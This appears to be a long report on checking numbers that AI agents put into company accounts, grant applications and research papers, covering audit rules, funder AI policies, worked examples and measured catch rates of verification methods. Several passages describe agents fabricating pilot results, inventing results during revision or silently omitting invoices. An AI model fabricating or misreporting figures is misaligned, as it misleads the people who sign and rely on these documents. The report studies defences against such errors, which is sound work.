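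The auditor first considers whether the threshold is low enough. Neither document gives a percentage, but according to the alert, a review is less precise if the reviewer investigates only differences close to the size of a material error. Reviewing each branch or product line is also usually more precise than reviewing the company total.

The auditor then looks at the data behind the comparison. If the reviewer relies on a report from the accounting system, the auditor has to test the controls that keep that report complete and accurate. PCAOB inspectors found audit firms that didn't test the logic of the queries that extracted the data. An agent that writes a new query each month would make this testing harder, because last month's test might not apply to this month's query.

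The auditor also needs evidence of what the reviewer did. According to the alert, a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. The auditor can obtain the reviewer's data, repeat the comparison, and check whether the reviewer investigated the right differences. *AS 2201* ranks such repetition as the strongest evidence, above inspecting documents, watching the work and asking questions. The auditor cannot conclude that a control works just because the accounts contain no errors.

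### How $1.5 million passes a 5% threshold

In an invented example, a manufacturer has four branches, each with forecast costs of $20 million for the year. Reviewers must investigate any difference of more than 5% from the forecast. An error of $1.2 million in the company's profit would be material.

An AI agent reads the invoices and enters them in the ledger. When one haulage company changes the layout of its invoices, the agent skips them, leaving out $1.5 million of freight costs at the northern branch. The branch spent $20.9 million, but the ledger shows $19.4 million. The ledger total is only 3% below the forecast, so the reviewer does not investigate, and the company reports $1.5 million too much profit.

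The missing amount is about 7% of the branch's true costs. A 5% threshold doesn't catch it because the reviewer compares the recorded total with the forecast. The branch had overspent, and leaving out the invoices brought the recorded total slightly below the forecast. Even when true and recorded costs are both within 5% of a $20 million forecast, the error can be as large as $2 million, if the branch spends $21 million and records $19 million.

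The result depends on how finely the reviewer divides the costs:

| Costs under review | Forecast | Ledger | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $80.0 million | $79.6 million | −0.5% | Passes |
| Northern branch | $20.0 million | $19.4 million | −3.0% | Passes |
| Freight at the northern branch | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | −32.5% | Reviewer investigates |

Finer divisions also produce more false alarms, because freight costs at one branch vary more than the company's total. A reviewer who has to explain dozens of harmless differences every month may start to accept any plausible reason. The alert distinguishes a review that can detect errors from one that only identifies and explains differences. If the agent says freight costs fell by a third because the branch negotiated better rates, the reviewer should ask to see the new contract.

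Small errors can also add up. If all four branches would otherwise have matched their forecasts, each could leave out $0.9 million without reaching the threshold. The total error would be $3.6 million, three times the material amount.

The accountant could find the missing invoices by reconciling the ledger with the haulage company's own statement, which lists what the company billed. Tracing the $19.4 million back to the ledger would not reveal them, because the ledger contains that figure. Nor would comparing the ledger with the agent's list of processed invoices, since both omit the same ones.

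The forecast can have the same fault if the agent prepared it from monthly totals that already lacked these invoices. Even the freight line might then show no difference. It is therefore safer for a person to set the expected figures before seeing the results, using information that did not pass through the agent.

### Inspection results

PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of audits each year. The PCAOB's report on the 2010 inspections includes 309 audits of both accounts and controls. In 46 of these (15%), the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion on controls, and in 39 of those 46, the auditor also had too little evidence for the opinion on the accounts. The 2013 alert lists insufficient testing of management reviews among the most frequent faults.

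The problem persisted in some of the audits described in the 2024 update. The auditors did not evaluate what the reviewer had done to check either the assumptions behind a valuation or the projections of revenue growth and costs that the company used to test whether its assets had lost value.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for an opinion on the accounts, the controls or both:

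| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether better audits explain the whole improvement. The SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and the board may have become more lenient. The post describes this as speculation because the inspection process is confidential.

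According to the post, the chance that random variation produced the drop is 1 in 14,000. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the calculation and the author checked it, but the post doesn't include the working. A standard one-sided test on the published counts gives about 1 in 19,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation either way. But inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so a change in how they choose could also lower the rate.

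These percentages reflect inspectors' grades of the auditor's evidence, not the share of errors that management reviews catch. An audit can fail inspection even if the manager's review was excellent and the accounts were right. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, a company would have to plant some in a copy of its accounts and count how many they found, as researchers have done with spreadsheets.

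Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* found that 71.5% of the managements that judged their controls ineffective in 2021 reports cited a lack of trained accounting staff. Auditors cited it in 48.7% of their adverse opinions. KPMG (2026) still lists a shortage of accounting staff or expertise among the main themes in the weaknesses companies reported in 2025. Companies that use AI agents to make up for this shortage will also have too few accountants to check the agents' work.

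### Restatements before and after the Act

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. If certification and better controls prevent errors, restatements should eventually become rarer. The number of US restatements rose in the first years after the Act, peaked in 2006 and then fell.

Closer checking also uncovers old errors, so the rise does not show that the Act made accounts worse. The PCAOB's 2024 update notes that audit firms often do extra work after a poor inspection, which has sometimes led companies to restate their accounts. The later fall is consistent with better controls, but companies may also have already corrected most of their old errors, or auditors may have become less strict.

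Changes in accounting guidance can also affect the count. In 2021, new guidance on special purpose acquisition companies, shell companies that raise money to buy another business, prompted a wave of restatements. Audit Analytics reports that the share of adverse assessments of controls in the finance industry rose from 9.5% to 18.8% that year, and links the increase to this guidance. A reader who compared only the yearly figures would wrongly conclude that controls had suddenly worsened.

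A more informative study would compare companies just large enough to need an auditor's opinion on their controls with companies just below the limit. Both groups would face the same economy and accounting rules. Even this would test only the effect of the auditor's opinion, because executives in both groups have to certify their reports.

### Generative AI in financial reporting

PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech to an advisory group, cites press reports that companies already use generative AI to help write management's discussion of the results and to gather information for journal entries. Some planned to have AI write the first draft of their financial statements as early as the following year.

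An agent's journal entries deserve the most attention because they change the ledger. A release check against the ledger can find a figure that an agent misstates in the text, but it will miss an error in the ledger because the text and the ledger will agree. *AS 2201* already requires auditors to evaluate how a company authorises and records journal entries and how much it relies on information technology, so auditors don't need a new rule to examine an agent's entries.

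These press reports describe how companies use AI but do not identify a false AI-generated figure in a filing. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case, because a company that restates its accounts has to explain the accounting error but may not say whether a person or an AI agent made the entry. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that such errors are rare.

According to the law firm King & Spalding, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned that AI could make fraud easier and weaken auditors' scepticism. He and other board members called for a "human-in-the-lead" model. Accounting Today's *PCAOB explores generative AI* reports that audit firms had already told the PCAOB in 2024 that they considered human review of AI output essential for both auditors and the companies' own staff.

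COSO, a group of accounting and finance organisations, published more detailed guidance in February 2026. Many US companies use its 2013 framework to assess their controls. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's 17 principles to eight types of AI use and sets minimum expectations for controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) lists some of these types, including extracting data, processing and reconciling transactions, and carrying out tasks autonomously.

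In its summary of COSO's guidance, the accounting firm EisnerAmper (2026) advises companies to treat AI output as an assertion that someone still has to validate. It also recommends starting with the data that enter the system, because errors there affect every later step. In the freight example, that would mean counting the invoices that arrived and comparing the total with the number the agent entered. The guidance is not law, but EisnerAmper expects auditors to refer to it more often when they assess controls over AI.

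### What a personal signature adds

A finance chief cannot retrace every figure in an annual report, so the signature depends on earlier reconciliations, reviews and audit work. Many companies also have divisional managers sign internal statements that their own figures are right. These statements add little assurance if the managers all relied on the same system report.

Certification mainly helps by giving two powerful executives a reason to care about the checks. Executives who face personal liability are more likely to pay for enough accountants and to delay a filing if a reconciliation doesn't balance. They also find it harder to blame a subordinate or a software supplier. Signing made no difference to the medical peer reviewers, but they had no staff to direct.

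The threat of prison applies only to executives who know that a report is false. In the freight example, the finance chief could certify the accounts in good faith. This limit might tempt executives to avoid learning about errors, which is probably why section 302 also makes them responsible for maintaining and evaluating the controls.

A company that uses agents could make the signature more informative by attaching the record of the check on each main figure, including the expected value, any difference the reviewer investigated and the evidence that settled it. The finance chief could also repeat one review each quarter from the original data, with someone else choosing which one. This would catch few errors directly, but it would show whether another person can follow the reviewers' records.

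## Grant applications: responsibility for preliminary data

A grant application mostly describes research that hasn't happened yet, so it contains fewer results than a paper, but those results can decide who gets the money. Someone senior signs the application for the institution, as with company accounts, but after far fewer checks.

### The numbers in an application

A grant application usually contains four kinds of numbers. Preliminary results, often from a small pilot study, suggest that the idea could work. A power calculation estimates how many people or samples the study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect. The budget gives the costs, and the track record lists the applicant's publications, earlier grants and awards.

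The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual researchers. Its *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026) limits the scientific case to five pages, the CV and track record to four, and the methods and work plan to seven. Applicants enter the budget in an online table. A Starting Grant can be worth €1.5 million over five years, before any additional funding.

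An agent could introduce errors into any of these parts. The ERC gives even a wrong order of authors in a publication list as an example of misrepresentation, and an agent tidying up the references could easily change that order.

ERC reviewers can't open the run record for a result, even if the applicant offers it, because the ERC disregards links to other documents and doesn't show reviewers the supporting files. But applicants who reach the second step have an interview of about 30 minutes, in which a panel member could ask where a result came from.

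### Who signs, and for what

Before submission, an application normally goes to the institution's grants office and then to an official who can sign for the institution. The grants office tends to concentrate on eligibility, the budget and missing forms. Its staff can compare a salary with the institution's pay scale, but they rarely have the files from the pilot study or the expertise to judge them.

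On the standard US federal form for research grants, the signing official certifies that the application is true, complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also expects the institution to obtain a similar written assurance from the lead researcher. Neither statement requires anyone to open the run record, so the official is in effect vouching for the applicant, who may be relying on an AI agent.

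The ERC relies even more on the applicant. The institution's legal representative signs a letter promising to support the project and give the researcher enough independence, but the letter does not cover the accuracy of the figures. The applicant fills in the general declarations for both parties, and the ERC explains that "We" there means the researcher and the institution.

In its work programme for 2027, the ERC (2026) makes the host institution primarily responsible for detecting and investigating misconduct. It expects institutions to have working structures for this and to make sure that no allegations are pending against the applicant. An institution could do all of this without seeing any result files. A simple improvement would be for the grants office to ask who checked the preliminary results and which files they used.

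### What funders require of applicants who use AI

NIH set out its policy in a notice, NIH (2025), and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) set out its own in *Notice to Research Community* (2023). The policy of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, is *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, which the University of Cambridge dates to September 2024. The ERC's governing council published a short position, ERC (2023), and last updated it in March 2026.

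| Funder | Disclosure of AI use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | The notice does not ask for it | Warns that AI use may lead to fabricated citations and other misconduct |
| NSF | Encouraged | Applicants are responsible for accuracy and authenticity |
| UKRI | Expected for substantive use, such as analysing data or generating code | Applicants must make sure that AI output contains nothing fabricated or falsified |
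| ERC | The position does not ask for it | Authors keep full responsibility for good scientific conduct |

None of these policies requires a named person to check the numbers against the run record. The European Commission's general advice comes closer. According to ERA-LEARN's *What are the European Commission's recommendations on the use of AI tools*, the Commission expects applicants to check that AI has introduced no errors, but it doesn't specify how.

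NIH has the strictest rule on authorship. Since its 25 September 2025 deadline, it has not accepted applications as original if AI substantially developed them or any of their sections. After some lead researchers used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, it also limited each to six a year. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may suspend or end the grant and refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations.

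The cap on applications might improve accuracy as a side effect, because there would be fewer numbers to check. If each application contains 50 numbers and each takes three minutes to trace, checking 40 applications takes 100 hours, while checking six takes 15. But the authorship rule could miss an AI agent's false pilot result if a person wrote the text around it. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't help either, because a false value such as 0.87 looks the same whether a person or an AI typed it.

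Disclosure is similarly limited because it tells the funder that an agent took part, but not whether anyone checked its work. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* makes disclosure compulsory, with some exceptions. At UKRI, assessors are not even allowed to take the use of AI into account. UCCS's *AI Usage in Proposals*, from a university grants office, goes further than disclosure. It includes wording in which the authors state that they have "reviewed and verified all content", which is more useful, provided they have done so.

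In December 2025, NSF's *Policy Notice* extended the definition of misconduct to include fabrication "through the use or assistance of" AI tools, including in proposals. NSF postponed its new proposal guide and then invited comments on a revised version until 24 August 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies and procedures*.

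From October 2026, UKRI is introducing eight changes to how it assesses applications, including in-person verification, such as an interview, for higher-risk awards. This could expose an applicant who has never read the pilot data, but it would be less likely to do so if the applicant had read the agent's summary carefully and believed it.

Reviewers may have fewer tools than applicants. In March 2026, the ERC (2026) barred reviewers from using AI to summarise or assess proposals, and from uploading any part of a proposal to an external AI system. These limits protect confidentiality and independent judgment, but they also prevent reviewers from using an external AI model to look for contradictions between the text and the tables. Applicants can do this before submitting if they are allowed to share the data with the model.

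### Honest error and recklessness

The US rules on misconduct in NIH-funded research are in 42 CFR part 93. Institutions have had to follow a revised version since January 2026. The rules define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. They cover proposals as well as finished research, even if the proposal is never funded.

A false number counts as misconduct only if the person departed significantly from accepted practice in the field and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must show that all of this is more likely than not. Honest error is not misconduct. The revised rules define recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

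Suppose an agent writes that "in our pilot study, 14 of 20 patients improved", although there was no pilot study, and the applicant submits the sentence unread. The applicant didn't intend to deceive anyone and didn't know the number was false. The case would therefore probably depend on whether the applicant was reckless.

The applicant would have trouble arguing that the risk was unknown, since NIH has warned in a notice that AI use can result in misconduct. Submitting a clinical result without reading it also seems a clear departure from accepted practice. ORI could therefore plausibly find recklessness, though it does not appear to have published such a finding in a similar case.

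An applicant who traced every number but overlooked one misattributed value would have a much better case for honest error. It's harder to judge someone who read the draft, found the result believable and never opened the files. That might be ordinary carelessness, or indifference if the same agent had invented results before. A dated record of what the applicant checked would help in either case, because investigators have to consider credible evidence of honest error.

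NSF's new wording makes it harder to blame the tool, but a finding of misconduct under its rules also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. In Britain, UKRI can bar a researcher from applying, even indefinitely, if an allegation of misconduct involving AI is upheld. The ERC excludes researchers from all its main 2027 calls if it rejected their proposals in the 2025 or 2026 calls because of a breach of integrity.

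### Two cases from before AI agents

Beginning in about 1992, Eric Poehlman, who studied obesity and ageing at the University of Vermont, put false data into 17 federal grant applications, much of it in the sections on preliminary studies. In 2000, a research assistant, Walter DeNino, noticed that values in a spreadsheet had changed after Poehlman revised it, and that the new values supported Poehlman's hypothesis. DeNino compared them with the patients' records and reported the differences to the university.

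ORI and federal prosecutors announced the outcome in March 2005, more than four years after the report and about 13 years after the first false application. By then, reviewers without access to the patients' records had recommended some of the applications for funding.

Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke University, stated in an NIH application that 6 of 33 patients had responded to the drug dasatinib. According to ORI's finding of November 2015, only four patients had enrolled and none had responded. Potti neither admitted nor denied the finding.

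Statisticians at another institution had questioned Potti's published work for several years. Duke suspended him in July 2010, after the newsletter The Cancer Letter reported that he had falsely claimed in grant applications to be a Rhodes scholar. ORI made its finding more than five years later. Outsiders could check the scholarship claim, but counting the trial's patients required access to its records. A colleague with that access could have compared the 33 patients in the application with the enrolment list in a few minutes.

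Both cases predate AI agents, and ORI treated both as misconduct by a person. They don't show how often agents invent preliminary data. But a false number from an agent would be just as hard for a reviewer to detect, and the applicant might not know it was false.

### A wrong effect size in a power calculation

Some errors in an application affect the research itself. In an invented example, a university group wants to test whether an exercise programme lowers blood pressure. In a pilot study with two groups of 20 people, blood pressure fell by 4 points more in the exercise group. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points.

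The effect size, *d*, is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 4/10, or 0.4. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With an effect size of 0.4, the formula gives 98.1, so the study needs 99 people per group.

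The pilot files also contain a standard deviation of 5 points, which measures how much repeated readings from the same person varied. The agent uses this one by mistake:

| | Correct calculation | Agent's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 5 points |
| Effect size | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| People per group | 99 | 25 |
| People in total | 198 | 50 |
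| Cost at €3,000 per person | €594,000 | €150,000 |
| Real chance of detecting a 4-point difference | 80% | 29% |

Halving the standard deviation doubles the effect size and cuts the required sample to about a quarter. If the programme does lower blood pressure by 4 points, the smaller study would probably fail to detect it. The funder would have spent €150,000, and 50 people would have taken part, on a study unlikely to give a clear answer.

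Repeating the calculation in the draft would not expose the mistake, because an effect size of 0.8 does give 25 people per group. Searching the files for the 5 would not expose it either, because the number is there. A release check would catch the mistake if the checker traced the 0.8 back to the pilot study and asked what the 5 represents. A run check could catch it earlier, if someone recalculated the effect size from the pilot data before the agent wrote the application.

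An outside reviewer might find an effect size of 0.8 surprisingly large for an exercise programme, but has nothing to compare it with if the application gives only that figure and the sample size. Applicants should therefore also state the difference, the standard deviation and the source of each.

Even the correct effect size can be a poor basis for choosing the study's sample size. With only 20 people per group in the pilot, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 10 points. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would need 393 people per group. It is often better to use the smallest difference that would matter to patients, chosen in a plan check before anyone sees the pilot results. If that difference were 3 points, the study would need 175 people per group.

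### After the correction

Correcting the sample size also changes the budget. The ERC adds 25% to most direct costs to cover overheads, so if these were the only costs, the total would rise from €187,500 to €742,500. The online form recalculates the total automatically, but the applicant has to type in the amount requested from the ERC. If the applicant doesn't update that field, the requested amount stays at €187,500, as though another funder were paying the remaining €555,000.

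The submission system can also introduce errors. If two people edit the form at once, the last save can overwrite the other person's changes, and the conversion to PDF occasionally alters a document. The ERC evaluates only the last version submitted before the deadline and accepts no corrections afterwards. It advises applicants to submit at least 48 hours early and to download and verify their files. The release check is best done on that downloaded copy, while there is still time to replace it.

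## The cases compared, with a worked checkpoint for a paper of 100 numbers

Researchers have measured catch rates for several of the checks described so far, but each study used its own documents, errors and checkers. The rates below therefore give a rough idea of how many errors each check catches, but they can't be used to rank the checks.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What the checker sees | Errors it can find | Measured catch rate | Cost |
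|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | Before the analysis | Data, metric and method, without results | Choices that leave room for selective reporting | None | A specialist's time |
| Chen's EviBound gates | Before and after each run | Evidence contract and experiment log | Missing runs and files | None that is reliable (eight tasks) | About 8% more running time |
| Double programming | After the analysis | Specification and trial data | Coding errors that the two programmers don't share | None | A second programmer's time |
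| Spreadsheet inspection in Bishop and McDaid's experiment | After the analysis | Formulas and data | Wrong formulas and entries | 58% for students, 72% for professionals | About half an hour per workbook |
| Luo and colleagues' AI audit | After the paper is written | Paper, logs and code | Selective reporting, leaked test data | 78%, with 30% false alarms | A model run, and a person's time for each flag |
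| Chen and colleagues' FabScore | After the paper is written | Paper and code, which it reruns | Experiments that differ from the text, fabricated results | Unknown, at most about 53% in one comparison | Computer time, too much for some long experiments |
| Search for the value | Release check | Text and result files | Values that appear nowhere | 6% | Almost nothing |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checking program | Release check | Text and labelled result files | Fabricated and misattributed numbers | 87%, with 51% false alarms | Usually under 40 minutes of computer time |
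| Their AI verifier | Release check | Each number with the three closest file entries | Fabricated and misattributed numbers | 64%, with 5% false alarms | One model call per number |
| AI judge in *Into the Unknown* | Outside review | Paper, code and logs | Mismatches between the paper and the work | Unknown | About 28 minutes per paper |
| Medical peer review in Schroter and colleagues' trial | Outside review | The paper | Contradictions, faults of method | About 30% of major errors | A little under two hours per reviewer |
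| A drug maker's quality unit | Before the document is used | The document and the rules it must meet | Wrong or missing requirements | None | A reviewer's time |
| Management review of accounts | Before filing | Recorded and expected totals | Large unexpected differences | None | An accountant's time each month |
| Signature of an executive or official | Release | Often only the document | None without other checks | None | Little time, but personal liability |

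Access to the underlying work seems to make auditing much more accurate. Luo and colleagues' auditor caught 78% of cases with that access but only 47% with the paper alone, and it raised more false alarms when it had only the paper.

No single check covers all four kinds of error, so an organisation needs someone to read the main scripts as well as someone to trace the numbers.

Drug regulation and company accounting have clear rules about who is responsible, but nobody seems to have published how many planted errors their reviews catch. Studies of AI-written papers include some catch rates, but those papers' authors often had no duty to check anything.

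### One hundred numbers, step by step

Suppose an agent writes a paper with 100 reported results. The organisation first runs Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program, which compares the words around each number with the labels in the result files. A person then traces every number that the program does not certify.

The rates for this example come from the study's held-out sample of 60 results from eight papers. After weighting, the program certifies 23% of results. About 95% of those are traceable, as are 57% of the results it leaves uncertified. For 100 numbers, that gives:

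| | Traceable | Untraceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by the program | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Left for a person | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| All | 66 | 34 | 100 |

If the person needs 5 minutes per number, the check takes

77 × 5 = 385 minutes, or about 6.4 hours

If the person catches 80% of the untraceable numbers, the paper still contains

33 × 0.2 + 1 ≈ 8

At a catch rate of 60%, it contains

33 × 0.4 + 1 ≈ 14

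Searching the files for each value would be much faster, but 87% of the untraceable numbers in the same sample passed such a search. At that rate, about 30 of the 34 would pass.

The 5 minutes per number and both catch rates are assumptions. At 3 minutes per number the check would take 3.9 hours, and at 10 minutes almost 13 hours. The calculation also assumes that the person never rejects a good number and corrects every bad one they catch.

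The measured rates are uncertain too. Only 31 of the 60 results were uncertified, and 12 of those were untraceable. Even if those 31 were a simple random sample, the 95% interval for the untraceable share would be about 22% to 58%. The 77 numbers the person checks could then include anywhere from 17 to 45 untraceable ones, and between 4 and 10 would remain in the paper at a catch rate of 80%. The true range is probably wider, because numbers from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together.

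Nor does this check show that the other 92 numbers are sound, because it doesn't cover selective reporting or faulty scripts.

### Can one person catch 80%?

One person would probably not catch 80% of the errors, judging by experiments on spreadsheets. *Sarbanes-Oxley* lists three experiments in which individuals found between 51% and 66% of the errors. Teams of three found just over 80%, so an organisation that wants to catch 80% may need three people to check all 77 numbers, which takes about 19 hours of work.

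Checks of software code have had worse results. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a study of code inspection in which individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%. At those rates, about 27 untraceable numbers would remain in the paper after a check by one person, and about 20 after a check by a team of three.

Tracing a number to a labelled file may be easier than finding a fault in code. It would probably help to show the checker the closest file entries for each uncertified number, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did for their annotators.

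*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* gives a one-hour limit for each inspection session. At that limit, the 6.4 hours would take seven sessions, so one person with other duties might need most of a week.

Corrections add more time. A person who catches 80% of the 33 untraceable numbers has about 26 to replace or remove. Rechecking those at 5 minutes each takes another 2.2 hours, which brings the total to 8.6 hours. That total excludes the time to find the right values and run any new experiments.

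### Ways to shorten the check

The program's loosest setting drops the minimum context score and allows one false value to score as well as the real number. On the held-out results, it certified 55% of the traceable numbers, compared with 34% at the strict setting, and 89% of its certifications were right, compared with 95%. It would certify about 41 of the 100 numbers, roughly 4 or 5 of them wrongly. It would also certify 8.7% of deliberately false values, compared with 1.3% at the strict setting, so it's a poor choice for an agent that tends to invent numbers.

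An AI verifier could also sort the numbers left for the person to check. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' comparison of methods, the verifier checked the numbers that the program had left uncertified and rejected 19 of the 29 untraceable ones and only 3 of the 43 traceable ones. At those rates, it would reject about 25 of the 77 numbers in the example, and about 22 of those 25 would be untraceable.

| Check | Numbers for a person | Hours | Untraceable numbers left if the person catches 80% | If the person catches 60% |
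|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks everything | 100 | 8.3 | 7 | 14 |
| Strict program, then a person checks the rest | 77 | 6.4 | 8 | 14 |
| Loose program, then a person checks the rest | 59 | 4.9 | 10 | 16 |
| Strict program and AI verifier, then a person checks what neither accepts | 25 | 2.1 | 17 | 21 |

The strict program saves the person almost two hours and lets through about one more error than checking everything by hand. The AI verifier saves much more time, but half of the untraceable numbers remain even with a good checker. That may be acceptable for an internal draft. For a document that leaves the organisation, it makes more sense to check the verifier's rejections first and then the rest.

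### Agents with more traceable numbers

The program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in four papers by GPT-6-Astra. At that rate, a person would have 24 numbers left to check in a 100-number paper by this agent, which would take two hours.

We can't use the held-out rates to estimate how many errors would remain, because the sample contains none of GPT-6-Astra's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues drew one, but the program had not finished processing it. The rates also don't match this agent's results. If 95% of the certified numbers are traceable, the program must have confirmed at least 72% of the agent's traceable numbers, about twice the 34% it confirmed in the sample.

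A pessimistic estimate would assume that 43% of the 24 uncertified numbers are untraceable, as in the sample, which gives about 10. A person who catches 80% of those would leave 2. If 5% of the certified numbers were also wrong, that would add 4, for a total of 6. Both percentages are probably too high for this agent, since the AI judge found no traceability failures in any of the agent's 15 papers.

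Checking time also depends on how many numbers a paper contains. GPT-6-Astra's four papers averaged 28 numbers, some of them settings, which would leave a person about 7 to check in 35 minutes. Papers by Claude Opus 5 averaged 236 numbers, of which the program certified 12%, and the same check would take about 17 hours per paper. An organisation might save more time by changing the agent, or by telling it to report fewer numbers, than by speeding up the checker.

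### Headline numbers and random samples

Checking only ten headline numbers takes 50 minutes. If untraceable numbers are as common among these as in the rest of the paper, the ten contain 3 or 4. A person who catches 80% of those still leaves about 31 untraceable numbers in the paper. Untraceable numbers may be less common among headline numbers, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect for Claude Opus 5.5, in which case the check would remove even fewer. It is still worth doing because readers rely on headline numbers most, but it provides little information about the others.

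A random sample of ten also leaves about 31, but it does indicate how bad the rest of the paper is. Suppose 5 of the 100 numbers are wrong. The chance that a sample of ten contains none of them is

95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

So the sample would contain none of the five wrong numbers 58% of the time. If the checker recognises only 80% of the wrong numbers in the sample, the chance of finding none of the five rises to 65%.

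| Numbers in the sample | Chance that it contains none of 5 wrong numbers | Chance that it contains none of 34 wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 1% |
| 20 | 32% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 | 16% | Under 0.1% |
| 45 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

A small sample is therefore likely to expose a very bad paper, but it can easily miss the few errors in a fairly good one. One sensible rule is to check every headline number and 20 of the others, and to check the whole paper if any of the 20 is wrong. Papers like those in the benchmark would nearly always need the full check. A paper from a more careful agent would often need only 30 checks, which would take 2.5 hours.

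The sample should be individual numbers drawn from the whole document. If someone instead picks one of ten tables and all five wrong numbers are in another, the checker will find none of them. Someone other than the agent should draw the sample after the text is final, because an agent that knows which numbers a person will check could take more care with those.

### A procedure for each destination

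The same seven steps can apply to all four kinds of document. Experiments support some of the steps, and others are judgments about what should work.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. A specialist edits and approves the plan before the analysis | Judgment. Scientists made 112 edits to the AI-drafted instructions and grading criteria for *Into the Unknown*, but nobody measured what they missed |
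| 2. After the analysis, someone reads the script behind each main result and compares the number of runs with the plan | Evidence that such faults are common, and judgment that a person will find them |
| 3. After the last edit, a program traces the numbers and a person checks the rest | Evidence from 211 hand-labelled results in one benchmark |
| 4. A number fails only if a person finds it wrong or unsupported | Evidence, since 57% of uncertified results in the held-out sample were traceable |
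| 5. The checker is not the person who ran the agent | Judgment, with indirect support from experiments on automation bias |
| 6. The checker records each number, the run it came from and the outcome | Judgment |
| 7. After any edit, a script lists the changed numbers and sentences, and the checker repeats the check for those | Evidence from Miyai and colleagues that agents invent results during revision, and judgment that this remedy works |

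The people and the records differ between destinations:

| Destination | Who checks | With what evidence | What blocks release | What reopens the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | A co-author who did not run the agent | All runs, including unused ones, and the code | An unsupported number or comparison, or a main script that does something else than the text describes | A new experiment for a referee, or a change to a result or its description |
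| Drug application | A second programmer for the main tables, a statistician for the specification, and a reviewer for the final text | Protocol, analysis plan, trial data and the output of both programs | An unexplained difference between the programs, or a missing result that the protocol requires | A change to the data, the specification, the AI model or the text |
| Company accounts | An accountant who did not prepare the entry, before the executives certify | Supplier and bank statements, and a forecast that did not pass through the agent | A difference that nobody has explained with outside records, or an entry that no person approved | A late ledger entry, or a change to a query or forecast |
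| Grant application | A colleague with access to the pilot data, before the official signs | Pilot data, enrolment list and the inputs to the power calculation | A preliminary result or effect size without a source, or a budget that does not fit the sample size | A change to the effect size, sample size or budget, or a new upload |

Most of this table is based on judgment, apart from the executives' certification, which US law requires, and double programming, which is common practice for a trial's main results.

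How thorough the check is should also depend on where the numbers will be used. For an article, the strict program and one person may be enough if a second person traces the headline numbers. For a drug application or company accounts, one person should check all the numbers, including those the program certified, and a second person should recalculate the main results from the original data. With 100 numbers and 20 main results, the first person needs 8.3 hours, and the second needs however long the recalculation takes. A grant application with 50 numbers takes about four hours, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

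Two of the triggers need more than a comparison of versions. If the effect size in a grant application changes, the checker also has to look at the sample size and the budget, even if nobody has edited them. If a drug company switches to a new model version, the numbers from the old version remain valid, but any table the new version writes needs a full check.

Deadlines put the last step, rechecking changes, at the greatest risk. At 5 minutes per number, rechecking 12 changes takes an hour. Whoever manages the submission should therefore stop all edits to results at least a day before the deadline, and earlier if the first check found many errors.
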